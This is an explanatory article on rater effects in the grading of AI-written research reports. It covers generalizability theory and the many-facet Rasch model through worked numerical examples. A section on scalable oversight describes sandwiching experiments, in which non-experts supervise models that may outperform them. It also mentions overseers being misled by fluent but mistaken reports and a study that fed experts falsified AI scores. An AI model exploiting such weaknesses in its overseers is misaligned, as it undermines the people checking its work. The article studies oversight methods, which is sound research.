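# Rater effects in the grading of AI-written work: methods from educational measurement

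## Why a grade reflects the judge as well as the work

Part of any grade for written work comes from the *rater*, the person or language model that assigns it. Some raters mark harder than others, and some give higher marks to everything that follows a polished introduction. Researchers in educational measurement, the design and study of tests, use the term *rater effect* for a systematic pattern in grades that comes from the rater and not from the work.

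Educational measurement has studied rater effects for about a century, mainly because two candidates who write equally good essays should get the same grade. AI research has faced the same problem more recently. Language models now write long research reports, and anyone who wants to know how good those reports are, or whether people can still supervise the models that write them, has to rely on somebody's grades.

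### An essay examination with trained raters

Large testing organisations train raters and test them before letting them score essays. *Constructed-Response Scoring* (McClellan, 2010) describes the usual procedure; McClellan directed human scoring at ETS, an American testing organisation. Raters first learn the *rubric*, the written criteria for each score level, from sample essays that content experts have already scored. They practise on further essays and discuss their mistakes. Then each rater takes a calibration test alone. Anyone who falls short of the required agreement with the experts gets more training and one more attempt, and anyone who fails again cannot score during that shift. Those who pass must calibrate again at the start of every later shift. The Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education also makes scorers for its state tests answer the question themselves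 before they score anyone else's answer.

The checking continues once real scoring starts. A scoring leader rereads a random sample of what each rater has scored. Organisers mix in essays that already have known scores but look like all the others. Some essays, or all of them in high-stakes programmes, go to two raters. Raters may also rescore essays from an earlier year, which shows whether the standard has changed. McClellan notes that the essays with known scores are clear examples of their level, so they don't show how raters handle borderline cases. Double scoring does cover those cases, but McClellan cautions that "Raters can agree and both be wrong in the same way."

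People who grade AI output seldom work under such controls. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026, *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*) write that many of these graders come from crowdsourcing sites or join for a single project, and that the groups can be small, poorly trained and unmotivated. They cite research that found few large rater effects among professional raters at big testing companies. In a small, untrained group, one or two unusual raters can shift the result.

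*Constructed-Response Test Questions* (Livingston, 2009) explains the two main kinds of rubric. In *holistic* grading, the rater reads the whole piece and gives it one grade, guided by a description of each level and by real examples, including some that only just reach or only just miss a level. In *analytic* grading, the rater awards points for separate features. A science answer might earn two points for a correct explanation, one for the general principle and one for a further valid example. A holistic rater might give an AI research report 7 out of 10, while an analytic rater might give the same report 8 for accuracy, 5 for its use of sources, 7 for reasoning and 9 for clarity.

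Two raters are more likely to reach the same score with an analytic rubric. However, Livingston recommends one only where the designer can name the important features in advance and the rater can judge each one separately. A long report partly meets these conditions. A rater can check whether each claim has a source without considering the rest of the report, but has to consider the whole report to judge whether its argument holds together. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for AI systems that write expert reports, takes a strongly analytic approach. Its taxonomy has seven dimensions and 25 sub-dimensions, and its rubric for report quality has 46 criteria and 101 separate items. A rater still has to judge each item, so the rater still influences the score, but through smaller judgements.

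### What changes when there is no answer key

A machine can score a multiple-choice test with, as Livingston puts it, "no room for differences of opinion". *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues, 2021) notes that essay raters, by contrast, typically cannot sort responses into correct and incorrect and must place them at a level instead.

Even experts often disagree about which of two reports is better. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports comparisons of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports, each judged by three experts from a pool of 16. Two experts preferred the same report 71.4% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Kappa, a statistic that rescales agreement so that chance level is 0 and perfect agreement is 1,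 was 0.428. It was higher for law and regulation (0.503) than for the arts (0.348). Harsh marking cannot explain these disagreements, because a harsh rater and a generous one can still prefer the same report.

### The sandwiching experiment

*Scalable oversight* is the problem of supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors at the task. It is hard to study directly because an experimenter needs some way to check whether the supervision worked. Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed a workaround she called sandwiching in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another, then try to help the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgements. Cotra had in mind "fuzzy" tasks, such as giving health advice, that have no simple automatic signal of success.

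Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, worked this out as an experimental design with three parties:

- The non-experts understand the task and mean well, but lack some skill or knowledge that it requires. They are the *overseers*.
- The model has most of the knowledge, but nobody can count on it to use that knowledge reliably.
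- The experts stay out until the end, when their judgement serves as the reference. Until then the overseers may not use any help from them, not even things the experts have already written.

In a version with long written work, an AI system writes a report and an overseer grades it, perhaps with help from an AI assistant. *Expert graders* then grade the same report, and the researchers compare the two sets of grades.

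The first experiment by Bowman and colleagues required no grading because it used multiple-choice questions with an existing answer key, which replaced the experts. People who could talk to an unreliable chat assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. Bowman and colleagues described leaving out the experts as a simplification to remove later.

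When the work is a long document, we can't ignore the judge's effect on the grade. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026), non-experts steered a model as it wrote the requirements document for a website. The score was the share of a list of intended requirements that the finished document met. In the large-scale runs, simulated users replaced people, and a language model decided whether the document met each requirement. That language model is a rater, and its grading tendencies affect every score in the experiment.

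### Two roles for a rater

A rater can be either an *instrument* or a *subject* in a study. An expert who grades a report to measure its quality is an instrument, and the researcher wants to remove any severity or halo from the expert's grades. An overseer in a sandwiching experiment is a subject, because the experiment uses the reports to test how well the overseer judges. If overseers are lenient towards fluent but mistaken reports, that leniency is a finding, and a statistical correction for it would remove the result the study was meant to measure.

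Wells (1907), in *A Statistical Study of Literary Merit*, suggested treating each grader's judgement as "a new measurement made with the same instrument". He then trusted the measurements that varied least, provided there was no "constant error". Rater effects are roughly this kind of error, so each rater is better thought of as a separate instrument with its own faults.

One study often uses judges both as instruments, to measure the work, and as subjects, to be tested themselves. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), scientists judged three AI-written papers that followed up their own published work, in random order and without knowing which system had written which. The scientists were the instruments, and the subject was an automated grading pipeline, whose verdicts the researchers compared with the scientists'. In *EduPanel* (2026), the same twelve experts filled both roles. They first rated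 12 teaching videos blind, and their ratings went into a consensus. In a second round, the researchers showed them an AI's scores and reasons, some of them falsified, to test whether the experts would notice.

### Quality, rater effect and error

The simplest way to write all this down is as a sum. If $x_{ij}$ is the grade that rater $j$ gives to report $i$, then

$$x_{ij} = q_i + b_j + e_{ij},$$

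where $q_i$ is the quality of the report, $b_j$ is the rater effect and $e_{ij}$ is error, meaning whatever is left over and follows no pattern. Suppose a report deserves a 7. A rater who usually grades two points too low, and who happens to be in a good mood worth one point, gives it 7 − 2 + 1 = 6. A rater with no such habit, on a day when the error is −1, also gives it a 6. Nobody can tell these cases apart from the one grade. If each rater grades many reports, the errors tend to cancel out, but the two-point habit stays however many reports the first rater reads.

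The formula doesn't specify where $q_i$ comes from. Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980), in *Rating the Ratings*, remark that some definitions of rating errors presuppose a true score that psychologists can never observe, so researchers use substitutes. Eckes (2017), in *Rater effects*, distinguishes studies that compare a rater with other raters from studies that compare a rater with an outside standard, usually the consensus of a group of experts. Sandwiching experiments are the second kind, so any fault in the experts' grades will look like a fault in the overseer.

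A single number $b_j$ describes only one rater effect, *severity*, which is the tendency to grade lower than others would on the same work (the opposite is *leniency*). A severe chemist might grade every report, good or bad, two points lower than colleagues would, giving a 5 where they would give a 7. Severity cancels out of the difference between two grades from the same rater, but not out of their ratio. Zhou and colleagues report a 54% improvement with one model, from 0.359 to 0.554. A judge more lenient by 0.1 on both documents would have given 0.459 and 0.654, and the same gain would have been a 42% improvement.

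The remaining effects need a more complicated $b$, or act on the error.

A rater shows *central tendency* when they overuse middle grades and avoid extreme ones. A rater who is unsure of the subject might give 5 to a report with invented citations and 6 to an excellent one. Saal and colleagues distinguish this from *restriction of range*, in which the grades bunch together anywhere on the scale, for example when every report gets an 8 or a 9.

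*Halo* means that grades on separate criteria resemble each other more than the work justifies. For example, a rater impressed by a report's prose might give it 9 for clarity and then 9 for accuracy, although several of its sources do not support the claims they are cited for. Similar grades alone do not prove halo, since some reports are good in every respect.

*Inconsistency* is unusually large scatter in one rater's grades, such as giving the same report an 8 in the morning and a 5 in the afternoon. It appears in the formula as a large $e_{ij}$ for that rater. Myford and Wolfe (2003), in *Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement*, call it randomness. They also list *differential severity*, which is harshness towards only some of the work, such as reports from one particular AI system.

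*Drift* is a change in a rater's severity or consistency over time. *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test* (Wendler, Glazer and Cline, 2019) attributes it to changes in how raters interpret and use the scoring criteria. For example, a rater might mark down the first ten reports for unsupported claims but let such claims pass by the fiftieth.

### Perfect correlation, no agreement

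Researchers often check raters by correlating their grades, which can mislead. In an invented example, raters A and B grade the same five reports on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Report | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 7 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Mean | 7 | 5 |

Correlation depends only on how far each grade lies from that rater's own mean. For both raters those distances are +1, −1, +2, −2 and 0, so the correlation is 1. But the two never give the same grade, so exact agreement is 0%. With a pass mark of 6, A passes four reports and B passes two. If A had graded one AI system's reports and B had graded equally good reports from another, the first system would have looked two points better.

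Eckes notes that raters can agree closely with each other and still be far from accurate. This seems a particular danger in oversight experiments, where several overseers may consult the same AI assistant and believe the same wrong answer.

### A short history

In 1890 the economist Francis Edgeworth wrote about the "element of chance" in competitive examinations. Saal and colleagues trace most of the vocabulary of rater effects to the years between the world wars. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike described halo as a tendency to think of a person as generally good or inferior. Kingsbury added high and low raters in 1922, along with a "fear of making distinctions", the forerunner of central tendency. Kneeland added "lenient" in 1929, and Ford added "severe" in 1931.

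Researchers took longer to agree on how to measure rater effects. When Saal and colleagues reviewed more than 20 articles from 1975 to 1977, they found four ways to calculate halo and three to calculate leniency, so two studies could both report halo but have measured different things.

Two statistical methods made the field more rigorous. In 1972 Lee Cronbach and three colleagues published their book on *generalizability theory*, which divides the variation in grades among its sources, such as the work, the raters and the tasks. In 1989 Mike Linacre published the *many-facet Rasch model*, which puts raters and the work they grade on a common scale to estimate each rater's severity.

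In 2025 and 2026 a number of researchers began to apply these tools to AI evaluation. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied Linacre's model to people who had graded AI-written summaries. *Rating the Raters* (2026) covers ratings of hate speech, and *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits separate models to human and machine raters of summaries. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) audits severity, halo and changes between model versions in essay scoring. The working assumption is that a machine is one more rater, whose agreement, severity and fairness somebody has to demonstrate. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) takes this assumption from earlier work on automated scoring. Most of the texts in these studies are short. A rater can read a summary or an online comment in full before grading it, but it is much less certain that a rater can do the same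 with a forty-page research report.

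## Generalizability theory: how much of the variation in grades comes from the judges

A single grade reflects both the quality of the report and the habits of its rater. If several raters grade the same reports, we can separate the two. *Generalizability theory* uses these grades to estimate how much of the variation comes from each source, and to predict how reliable the grades would be with more raters or more pieces of work.

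Classical test theory, the older approach, splits every score into a true score and a single error term. *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992) describes how generalizability theory uses analysis of variance to divide that error into parts. This matters because the parts have different remedies. Adding a second rater reduces the error from disagreement between raters, but not the error that arises when an AI system happens to get a hard question.

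### Choosing what to generalize over

In Brennan's example, a researcher named Mary Smith wants to measure how well people write. She starts by deciding which essay prompts and raters she would accept. Prompts and raters are her two *facets*, the features of the grading situation that can affect the grade. All the combinations she would accept make up her *universe of admissible observations*. The theory has no rule about whom to include. Smith might accept only college instructors with a PhD in English, but then her results may be of little use to a researcher who wants high school teachers. Someone who studies AI-written chemistry reports must make a similar choice, perhaps between research chemists and anyone with a chemistry degree.

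Smith's scores are meant to distinguish between the people who write the essays, so those people are her *object of measurement*. In AI evaluation, the object of measurement may be individual reports or the AI systems that wrote them, and in a sandwiching experiment it can be the overseers.

Each object has a *universe score*, the average grade it would get across every combination of conditions to which the researcher wants to generalize. It replaces the true score and is a more modest idea, because a report's universe score is only the average opinion of all acceptable raters. If they would all miss the same invented citation, the score is too high.

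In a *crossed* design every rater grades every report, while in a *nested* design each report has its own raters. Nesting saves work, but it mixes up differences in rater severity with differences in report quality.

The researcher must also say whether each facet is *random* or *fixed*. Raters are random if they stand for a larger group, and fixed if the researcher only cares about those particular raters. A simple test is whether a repeat of the study would use the same raters. Fixing a facet makes the results look more reliable because the claim is narrower. With three prompts and two raters, Smith's reliability (on a scale from 0 to 1) is .74. A colleague who would always use the same three prompts can report .88 from the same estimates, but he can't generalize to a fourth prompt.

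In a *G-study* (G for generalizability), the researcher collects grades and estimates the *variance components*, the amounts of variation in single grades that come from each facet or combination of facets. In a *D-study* (D for decision), the researcher then uses those components to predict the reliability of other designs without collecting new grades. Brennan advises making the G-study large and fully crossed. A nested G-study cannot separate some components, so the researcher cannot use it to predict the reliability of a crossed design.

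### Four reports and three raters

*Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2003) gives the formulas for the simplest case, a crossed design with one facet. In an invented example, three raters each grade four reports from 0 to 10.

| Report | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
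| Mean | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

We first calculate a *mean square* for each source of variation. The report means differ from the overall mean of 4 by −2, −1, +1 and +2, and the squares of these differences add up to 10. Each report mean is the average of three grades, so we multiply by 3 to get 30, then divide by the number of reports minus one, which gives a mean square for reports of 30 / 3 = 10.

The three rater means differ from the overall mean by −1, 0 and +1, and the squares of these differences add up to 2. The mean square for raters is this sum times the number of grades per rater (4), divided by the degrees of freedom (3 − 1 = 2), or 2 × 4 / 2 = 4.

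The *residual* is the part of a grade that the report means and rater means don't explain. Report A averages 2 and Rater 1 grades one point below the overall mean, so we would expect Rater 1 to give A a 1. The actual grade is 2, so the residual is +1. Of the twelve residuals, four are +1, four are −1 and four are 0, so their squares add up to 8. Dividing 8 by (4 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 6 gives a residual mean square of 1.33.

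The second step turns mean squares into variance components. This takes some subtraction, because the report means would differ a little even if all four reports were equally good, just from leftover error. If $\sigma^2_p$ is the variance between reports, $\sigma^2_r$ the variance between raters and $\sigma^2_{pr}$ the residual variance, the mean squares have these expected values:

$$E[MS_p] = \sigma^2_{pr} + 3\sigma^2_p, \qquad E[MS_r] = \sigma^2_{pr} + 4\sigma^2_r, \qquad E[MS_{pr}] = \sigma^2_{pr}.$$

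Solving for the components gives

$$\hat\sigma^2_p = \frac{10 - 1.33}{3} = 2.89, \qquad \hat\sigma^2_r = \frac{4 - 1.33}{4} = 0.67, \qquad \hat\sigma^2_{pr} = 1.33.$$

The three components add up to 4.89. Differences between reports make up 59% of that, differences in severity 14%, and the residual 27%. The residual includes both a rater's liking for a particular report and the rater's inconsistency. Separating the two would require each rater to grade the same report more than once.

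### Ranking, pass marks and the number of raters

In the D-study, having $n$ raters grade every report and averaging their grades divides the error variance by $n$. Which errors we should count depends on what the grades are for.

Suppose we only want to rank the reports. Severity cancels out when the same raters have graded all of them, so only the residual matters. This is *relative error*. With a pass mark, severity counts too, and that is *absolute error*. Their variances are

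$$\sigma^2(\delta) = \frac{\sigma^2_{pr}}{n}, \qquad \sigma^2(\Delta) = \frac{\sigma^2_r}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{pr}}{n}.$$

Each kind of error has its own coefficient. The *generalizability coefficient* $E\rho^2$ suits rankings, and the *dependability coefficient* $\Phi$ suits pass marks and any other use where the number itself has to mean something:

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_p}{\sigma^2_p + \sigma^2(\delta)}, \qquad \Phi = \frac{\sigma^2_p}{\sigma^2_p + \sigma^2(\Delta)}.$$

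With one rater, $E\rho^2$ = 2.89 / (2.89 + 1.33) = .68 and $\Phi$ = 2.89 / (2.89 + 0.67 + 1.33) = .59. With three raters the relative error variance falls to 0.44 and the absolute error variance to 0.67, and the coefficients rise to .87 and .81. The same arithmetic works for numbers of raters that nobody has tried:

| Raters per report | Ranking ($E\rho^2$) | Pass mark ($\Phi$) | Typical absolute error, in points |
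|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .68 | .59 | 1.4 |
| 2 | .81 | .74 | 1.0 |
| 3 | .87 | .81 | 0.8 |
| 5 | .92 | .88 | 0.6 |
| 7 | .94 | .91 | 0.5 |

The last column is the square root of the absolute error variance and is often the most useful one. With a single rater, a grade of 6 could easily belong to a report whose universe score is 5 or 7. The generalizability coefficient is roughly the correlation to expect between the average grades from two separate panels of the same size. In this design, its estimate equals Cronbach's alpha, a reliability statistic common in the social sciences.

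High coefficients are harder to raise than low ones. Brennan calculates that going from .50 to .55 takes 22% more measurements, while going from .90 to .95 takes 111% more.

These figures assume a crossed design. If each report had its own single rater, differences in rater severity would affect the ranking, and the coefficient for ranking would drop from .68 to .59. A project that gives each report to whichever rater is free has this lower coefficient even if it never sets a pass mark.

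For a particular pass mark $\lambda$, Brennan and Michael Kane devised a more specific coefficient, where $\mu$ is the average universe score:

$$\Phi(\lambda) = \frac{\sigma^2_p + (\mu - \lambda)^2}{\sigma^2_p + (\mu - \lambda)^2 + \sigma^2(\Delta)}.$$

If the average universe score in the example is 4, the coefficient for a single rater is .59 with a pass mark of 4 and about .78 with a pass mark of 6. Pass-or-fail decisions are least dependable when the pass mark is near the average score.

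All of these coefficients also depend on how much the reports differ, which has nothing to do with the raters. Suppose the same three raters, with the same errors, graded reports from several strong AI systems, and the variance between reports was only 0.25. The generalizability coefficient would fall from .87 to .36, only because the differences the raters had to detect were smaller. It therefore makes sense to publish the error in points and the variance components next to any coefficient.

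### More tasks or more raters

Most evaluations want to judge the writer and not one piece of writing, which brings in tasks as a second facet. Some people do well on one task and badly on the next, while others do the reverse. This is the *person × task interaction*. With $p$ now standing for persons, $t$ for tasks and $r$ for raters, the error variances for a crossed design with $n_t$ tasks and $n_r$ raters are

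$$\sigma^2(\delta) = \frac{\sigma^2_{pt}}{n_t} + \frac{\sigma^2_{pr}}{n_r} + \frac{\sigma^2_{ptr}}{n_t n_r},$$

$$\sigma^2(\Delta) = \sigma^2(\delta) + \frac{\sigma^2_t}{n_t} + \frac{\sigma^2_r}{n_r} + \frac{\sigma^2_{tr}}{n_t n_r}.$$

Adding raters does not reduce the person-by-task term $\sigma^2_{pt}/n_t$. If that term is large, a panel of a hundred raters will measure very precisely how someone did on the sampled tasks but give a poor estimate of how they would do on tasks in general.

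The person × task interaction is usually large. Shavelson, Gao and Baxter (1993), in *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, analysed five sets of practical tests and found that this interaction was the biggest source of error in all five. In one set, schoolchildren ran experiments to find out which paper towel soaks up the most water. In another, Marine Corps riflemen did tasks such as setting up a helicopter landing zone or performing CPR while two retired non-commissioned officers scored each step.

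| Test | Share of variance from person × task | Tasks needed for a coefficient of about .80 |
|---|---|---|
| School science | 82% | 23 |
| School mathematics | 49% | 15 |
| California state science test | 48% | 8 |
| Navy machinist's mates | 60% | 17 |
| Marine Corps riflemen | 55% | 35 |

The components for raters, and for raters combined with persons or with tasks, were zero or negligible. Shavelson and colleagues concluded that one well-trained rater might be enough. They also considered the objection that the tasks were too different from each other, but found large interactions even among six nearly identical puzzles about the contents of a "mystery box". They concluded that task sampling variability appears to be real rather than an artifact.

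Brennan (2000), in *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory*, reanalyzed the California data, in which three raters scored five tasks. The variance component for raters was .003, compared with .298 for persons and .493 for the person × task interaction. Five tasks with three raters each, or fifteen grades per student, gave a generalizability coefficient of .73 and a dependability coefficient of .70. Ten tasks with one rater would need only ten grades per student and would raise the coefficients to .82 and .80. Brennan found the same pattern in other published studies, including tests of listening and writing.

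His components also show what happens to a fixed budget of twelve grades per person:

| Tasks | Raters per task | Generalizability coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | .85 |
| 6 | 2 | .76 |
| 4 | 3 | .69 |
| 2 | 6 | .54 |
| 1 | 12 | .37 |

In AI evaluation, the AI system takes the place of the person being tested, and the research question takes the place of the task. A team that wants to know which of several systems writes better reports should usually spend money on more questions before more raters per report. The case is stronger than for schools, where every extra task took another fifteen minutes of each child's time, because a system can write another report cheaply and most of the cost is in the reading. But if the team wants to know whether one particular report is fit to publish, other reports won't help, and it can reduce the error only by adding raters or improving them.

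The coefficient also depends on how raters are assigned to prompts. In Brennan's writing example, with three prompts and two raters per prompt, it was .74 when the same pair graded everything and .76 when each prompt had a new pair. Both designs use the same number of grades, and the second does better because six people's preferences average out better than two people's. This benefit depends on each pair grading every writer's answer to its prompt. For AI systems, the same raters should therefore grade all the systems' reports on one question, and other raters can grade the reports on the next.

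The near-zero rater components may not hold for AI-written reports, because the raters in these studies had training and precise scoring rules. Brennan cites studies by Starch and Elliott from 1912 and 1913 in which teachers gave widely different grades to the same school essays and geometry answers. He also notes that raters agree less when each student picks a topic or hands in a unique product, as in a portfolio. A set of long reports on different questions, graded by people hired for one project, is closer to those cases than to the paper towels task. A small crossed G-study beforehand would show how large the rater component is.

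Part of the apparent task effect may come from the occasion on which the task is done. Shavelson and colleagues had 26 students do two science tasks in May and again in October. The person × task component made up 32% of the variance, but the interaction of person, task *and occasion* made up 59%, meaning that a student might do better on one task in May and on the other in October. *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments* (1999) discusses the resulting problem that most tests give each task only once, so what looks like a difference between tasks may be partly a difference between days. An AI system can also write a good report on a question and a poor one on the same question an hour later, but this problem is easy to solve because the researcher can ask each question twice.

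### What high agreement leaves out

Many studies only publish the agreement between raters, and that number is nearly always higher than the generalizability coefficient. Two raters who score the same answers to the same task have, in effect, a fixed task. In the California data the expected correlation between two raters on one task is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_p + \sigma^2_{pt}}{\sigma^2_p + \sigma^2_{pt} + \sigma^2_{pr} + \sigma^2_{ptr}} = \frac{.298 + .493}{.298 + .493 + .000 + .148} = .84.$$

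If the score is meant to describe the student's ability in science, the person × task component counts as error, and the coefficient is .298 / .939 = .32. The earlier coefficient is also correct, but it doesn't measure how reliably the score reflects that ability.

Adjudication can inflate agreement further. Some testing programmes call in a third rater when the first two differ by more than a point, so the final pair of grades nearly always looks close. Brennan warns that adjudication helps only if the third rater knows the scoring rules and isn't swayed by the earlier grades.

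A researcher can also get high agreement by running the same language model on the same text many times. Kishore's (2026) tutorial *How many prompts, models, and runs?* works through this with data simulated from variances chosen in advance, so the results illustrate the arithmetic and are not evidence about any real model. In the simulation, three models each grade 120 short emails by language learners, using four wordings of the same instructions and five runs per wording, for a total of 7,200 grades.

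Repeated runs of one model with one prompt agree at about .93. For a single run of that setup, the generalizability coefficient is .74 and the dependability coefficient is .67. The difference between .93 and .74 comes entirely from what counts as signal. The variance between emails is 1.089. Prompts rank the emails differently (.052), as do models (.154) and combinations of prompt and model (.072), and run-to-run variation adds .108. Differences in ranking that are specific to a model and prompt recur when the same pair runs again, so everything except run-to-run variation counts as signal, and the agreement is 1.367 / 1.475 = .93. If a researcher wants the grade to hold for other suitable models and prompts, only the variance between emails counts, and the coefficient is 1.089 / 1.475 = .74.

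The D-study shows that repeating the same model and prompt improves reliability only slightly in this setup. Five runs of one model and prompt raise the coefficient from .74 to .78, while four runs spread over two models and two prompts raise it to .88. Using all three models and all four prompts, with one run each, raises it to .93, or to .98 if the researcher treats the three models as fixed.

Kishore also built a flaw into the simulated models. For each standard deviation increase in email length, their grades rose by 0.23 points more than the simulated human raters' grades did. None of the reliability or agreement checks detected this. An error that every rater shares becomes part of the universe score, which raises the coefficients.

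### Real grades from people and models

*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) applies a similar analysis to real grades. Thirty American college students each wrote two stories and two email replies for the AP Chinese exam, which can earn students college credit. Two trained human raters and seven language models, from ChatGPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, graded all 120 texts from 0 to 6.

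With two tasks of each type and two raters, the generalizability coefficient was .81 for human raters and .71 for the models. The models scored lower because they disagreed more about which texts were better. Their residual component was .311 for stories and .396 for emails, compared with .068 and .088 for the humans. The human raters differed more in severity, so a check of average grades alone would have favoured the models. The rater component was .091 for stories and .096 for emails among the humans, compared with .036 and .000 among the models.

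The results for the email replies also show how much scores depend on the task. With the task held fixed, two human raters correlate at .85, but with one rater and one randomly chosen task, the coefficient is .54. For the models, the drop is from .65 to .29. The person × task component was larger than the person × rater component for both human and model raters and for both types of text.

Song and colleagues also tried mixed panels. One human with two models did better than three models, but for the emails it did worse than one human with one model. This is because the human grade counts for a third of the average in the larger panel instead of half, and the extra model doesn't make up for that. Newer models have since replaced all seven models tested, so the coefficients are dated, but the weights would have the same effect in any panel where some raters are noisier than others.

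Classroom observation is a much harder grading task. *All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025) used ratings of maths lessons in American primary schools. The 63 human experts had passed a certification exam and attended calibration meetings every two weeks, but the generalizability coefficient of their ratings was only .114 over all the rated items together. The object of measurement is the teacher, so differences between one teacher's lessons count as error, as do disagreements between raters. The coefficient was .106 for smaller language models that Hardy trained on lesson transcripts, and .007 for an earlier set of ratings from a GPT model with three different prompts.

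Agreement with human raters can also be misleading. On the quality of a teacher's explanations, the trained models correlated at .46 with a randomly chosen human rater, while human raters correlated with each other at .27. But the models' generalizability coefficient on this item was .00, compared with .15 for the humans. Hardy suggests that the models had learned speech patterns that accompany high ratings but aren't specific to good explanations. In his D-studies, trained models could sometimes save a great deal of human observation, while adding the GPT ratings made the human ratings less reliable.

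*Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) applied the method to errors instead of grades. Sixteen language models rated lesson transcripts from the same schools, and Hardy and Kim compared the ratings with how much each teacher's students had learned. They split the squared error into components. The choice of model accounted for 7% of it, the prompt for 2%, and the combination of model and prompt for another 2%. Interactions with the particular transcript accounted for much more: 19% came from model, rating item and transcript together, and 14% from model, prompt and transcript together. No model or prompt was reliably the right choice, because the errors varied from transcript to transcript. Student learning is a noisy benchmark, and these percentages can't be compared with the components from the AP Chinese study, which describe variation in grades.

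### Few raters, uneven scales and individual judges

A variance is hard to estimate from a few cases, and most studies have only a few raters. In the four-report example, the severity component is 0.67 with all three raters, 0.08 without Rater 3, and 1.83 without Rater 2. Any D-study prediction about pass marks would change with that component. In Kishore's three-model simulation, the estimate for differences in severity between models was .077, with a 95% interval from .020 to 4.136. Hardy and Kim's estimate of 2% for prompts has an interval from 0 to 58%.

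Variance estimates can even be negative, which a real variance can't be. Shavelson and colleagues and Song and colleagues both followed the usual practice of replacing negative estimates with zero, so a published zero may only mean that the variance was too small to measure with that sample. The best solution is to use more levels of the facet. Kishore recommends six to ten wordings of a prompt, which take little effort to write. When only a few models are usable, it may be more honest to treat them as fixed and limit the conclusions to them.

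The arithmetic also treats grades as *equal-interval*, meaning that the step from 4 to 5 is as large as the step from 9 to 10. Raters may not use the scale this way. If they give a 10 only to a flawless report but move freely between 4 and 6, a one-point disagreement near the top reflects a larger difference in judgment than one in the middle, yet both add the same amount to the residual. The problem is worst on short scales where many grades cluster at one end. In that case, Kishore advises checking the results against a statistical model that assumes only that the grades are ordered.

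Finally, variance components describe a group of raters and don't provide corrected grades. A severity component of 0.67 means that raters like these typically lie about 0.8 points above or below their average. If only Rater 1 had graded report D, it would have a 5, and we couldn't tell from the component that it should be raised. The residual is also an average. In the example, Rater 2 produces half of the total squared residual and the other two raters a quarter each, but the residual would still be 1.33 if each had produced a third.

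## The many-facet Rasch model: measuring how severe each judge is

To correct a particular report's grade, we need to know how severe its raters were. The many-facet Rasch model estimates a severity for each rater, a quality for each report and a difficulty for each criterion, all in the same unit. Linacre built it on a model that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch developed for test questions.

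### From pass or fail to a longer scale

Suppose that raters can only pass or fail a report on each criterion. If $P$ is the probability of a pass, the model is

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \text{quality} - \text{difficulty} - \text{severity}.$$

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of .75 means odds of 3 to 1, and the logarithm of 3 is about 1.1, which we write as 1.1 *logits*. The model uses log odds because they can take any value, so we can add and subtract freely, whereas a probability has to stay between 0 and 1.

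Suppose a report has quality 1 and a criterion has difficulty 0. With a lenient rater of severity −1, the log odds of a pass are 1 − 0 + 1 = 2, which gives odds of about 7.4 to 1 and a probability of .88. With a severe rater of severity +1, the log odds are 0 and the probability is .50. The same two raters would pass an excellent report of quality 4 with probabilities of .99 and .95. Severity therefore matters most for borderline reports, whereas in the simple sum of quality, rater effect and error, a severe rater takes the same number of points off every report.

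With more than two grades, the model applies the same idea to each step between neighbouring grades:

$$\ln\frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}} = \theta_n - \beta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k.$$

- $P_{nijk}$ is the probability that rater $j$ gives report $n$ the grade $k$ on criterion $i$, and $P_{nij(k-1)}$ is the probability of the grade just below.
- $\theta_n$ is the quality of the report.
- $\beta_i$ is the difficulty of the criterion, which is high if good grades on it are rare.
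- $\alpha_j$ is the severity of the rater.
- $\tau_k$ is the *threshold* for grade $k$, the extra difficulty of the step up from $k-1$. When $\theta_n - \beta_i - \alpha_j$ equals $\tau_k$, the two grades are equally likely.

In this version all raters share the same thresholds, an assumption that fails for raters who avoid the ends of the scale.

In an invented example with grades from 1 to 4, let the three thresholds be −2, 0 and 2. The report again has quality 1 and the criterion difficulty 0. For a rater of severity 0, the log odds of the three steps are 1 + 2 = 3, 1 − 0 = 1 and 1 − 2 = −1. Grade 1 gets a weight of 1, and the weight of each higher grade is $e$ raised to the sum of the log odds of the steps up to that grade: $e^3$ = 20.1 for grade 2, $e^{3+1}$ = 54.6 for grade 3 and $e^{3+1-1}$ = 20.1 for grade 4. Dividing each weight by the total, 95.8, gives the probability of each grade.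 The expected grade is the average of the grades weighted by these probabilities.

| Severity | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Expected grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | .00 | .06 | .47 | .47 | 3.40 |
| 0 | .01 | .21 | .57 | .21 | 2.98 |
| +1 | .06 | .44 | .44 | .06 | 2.50 |

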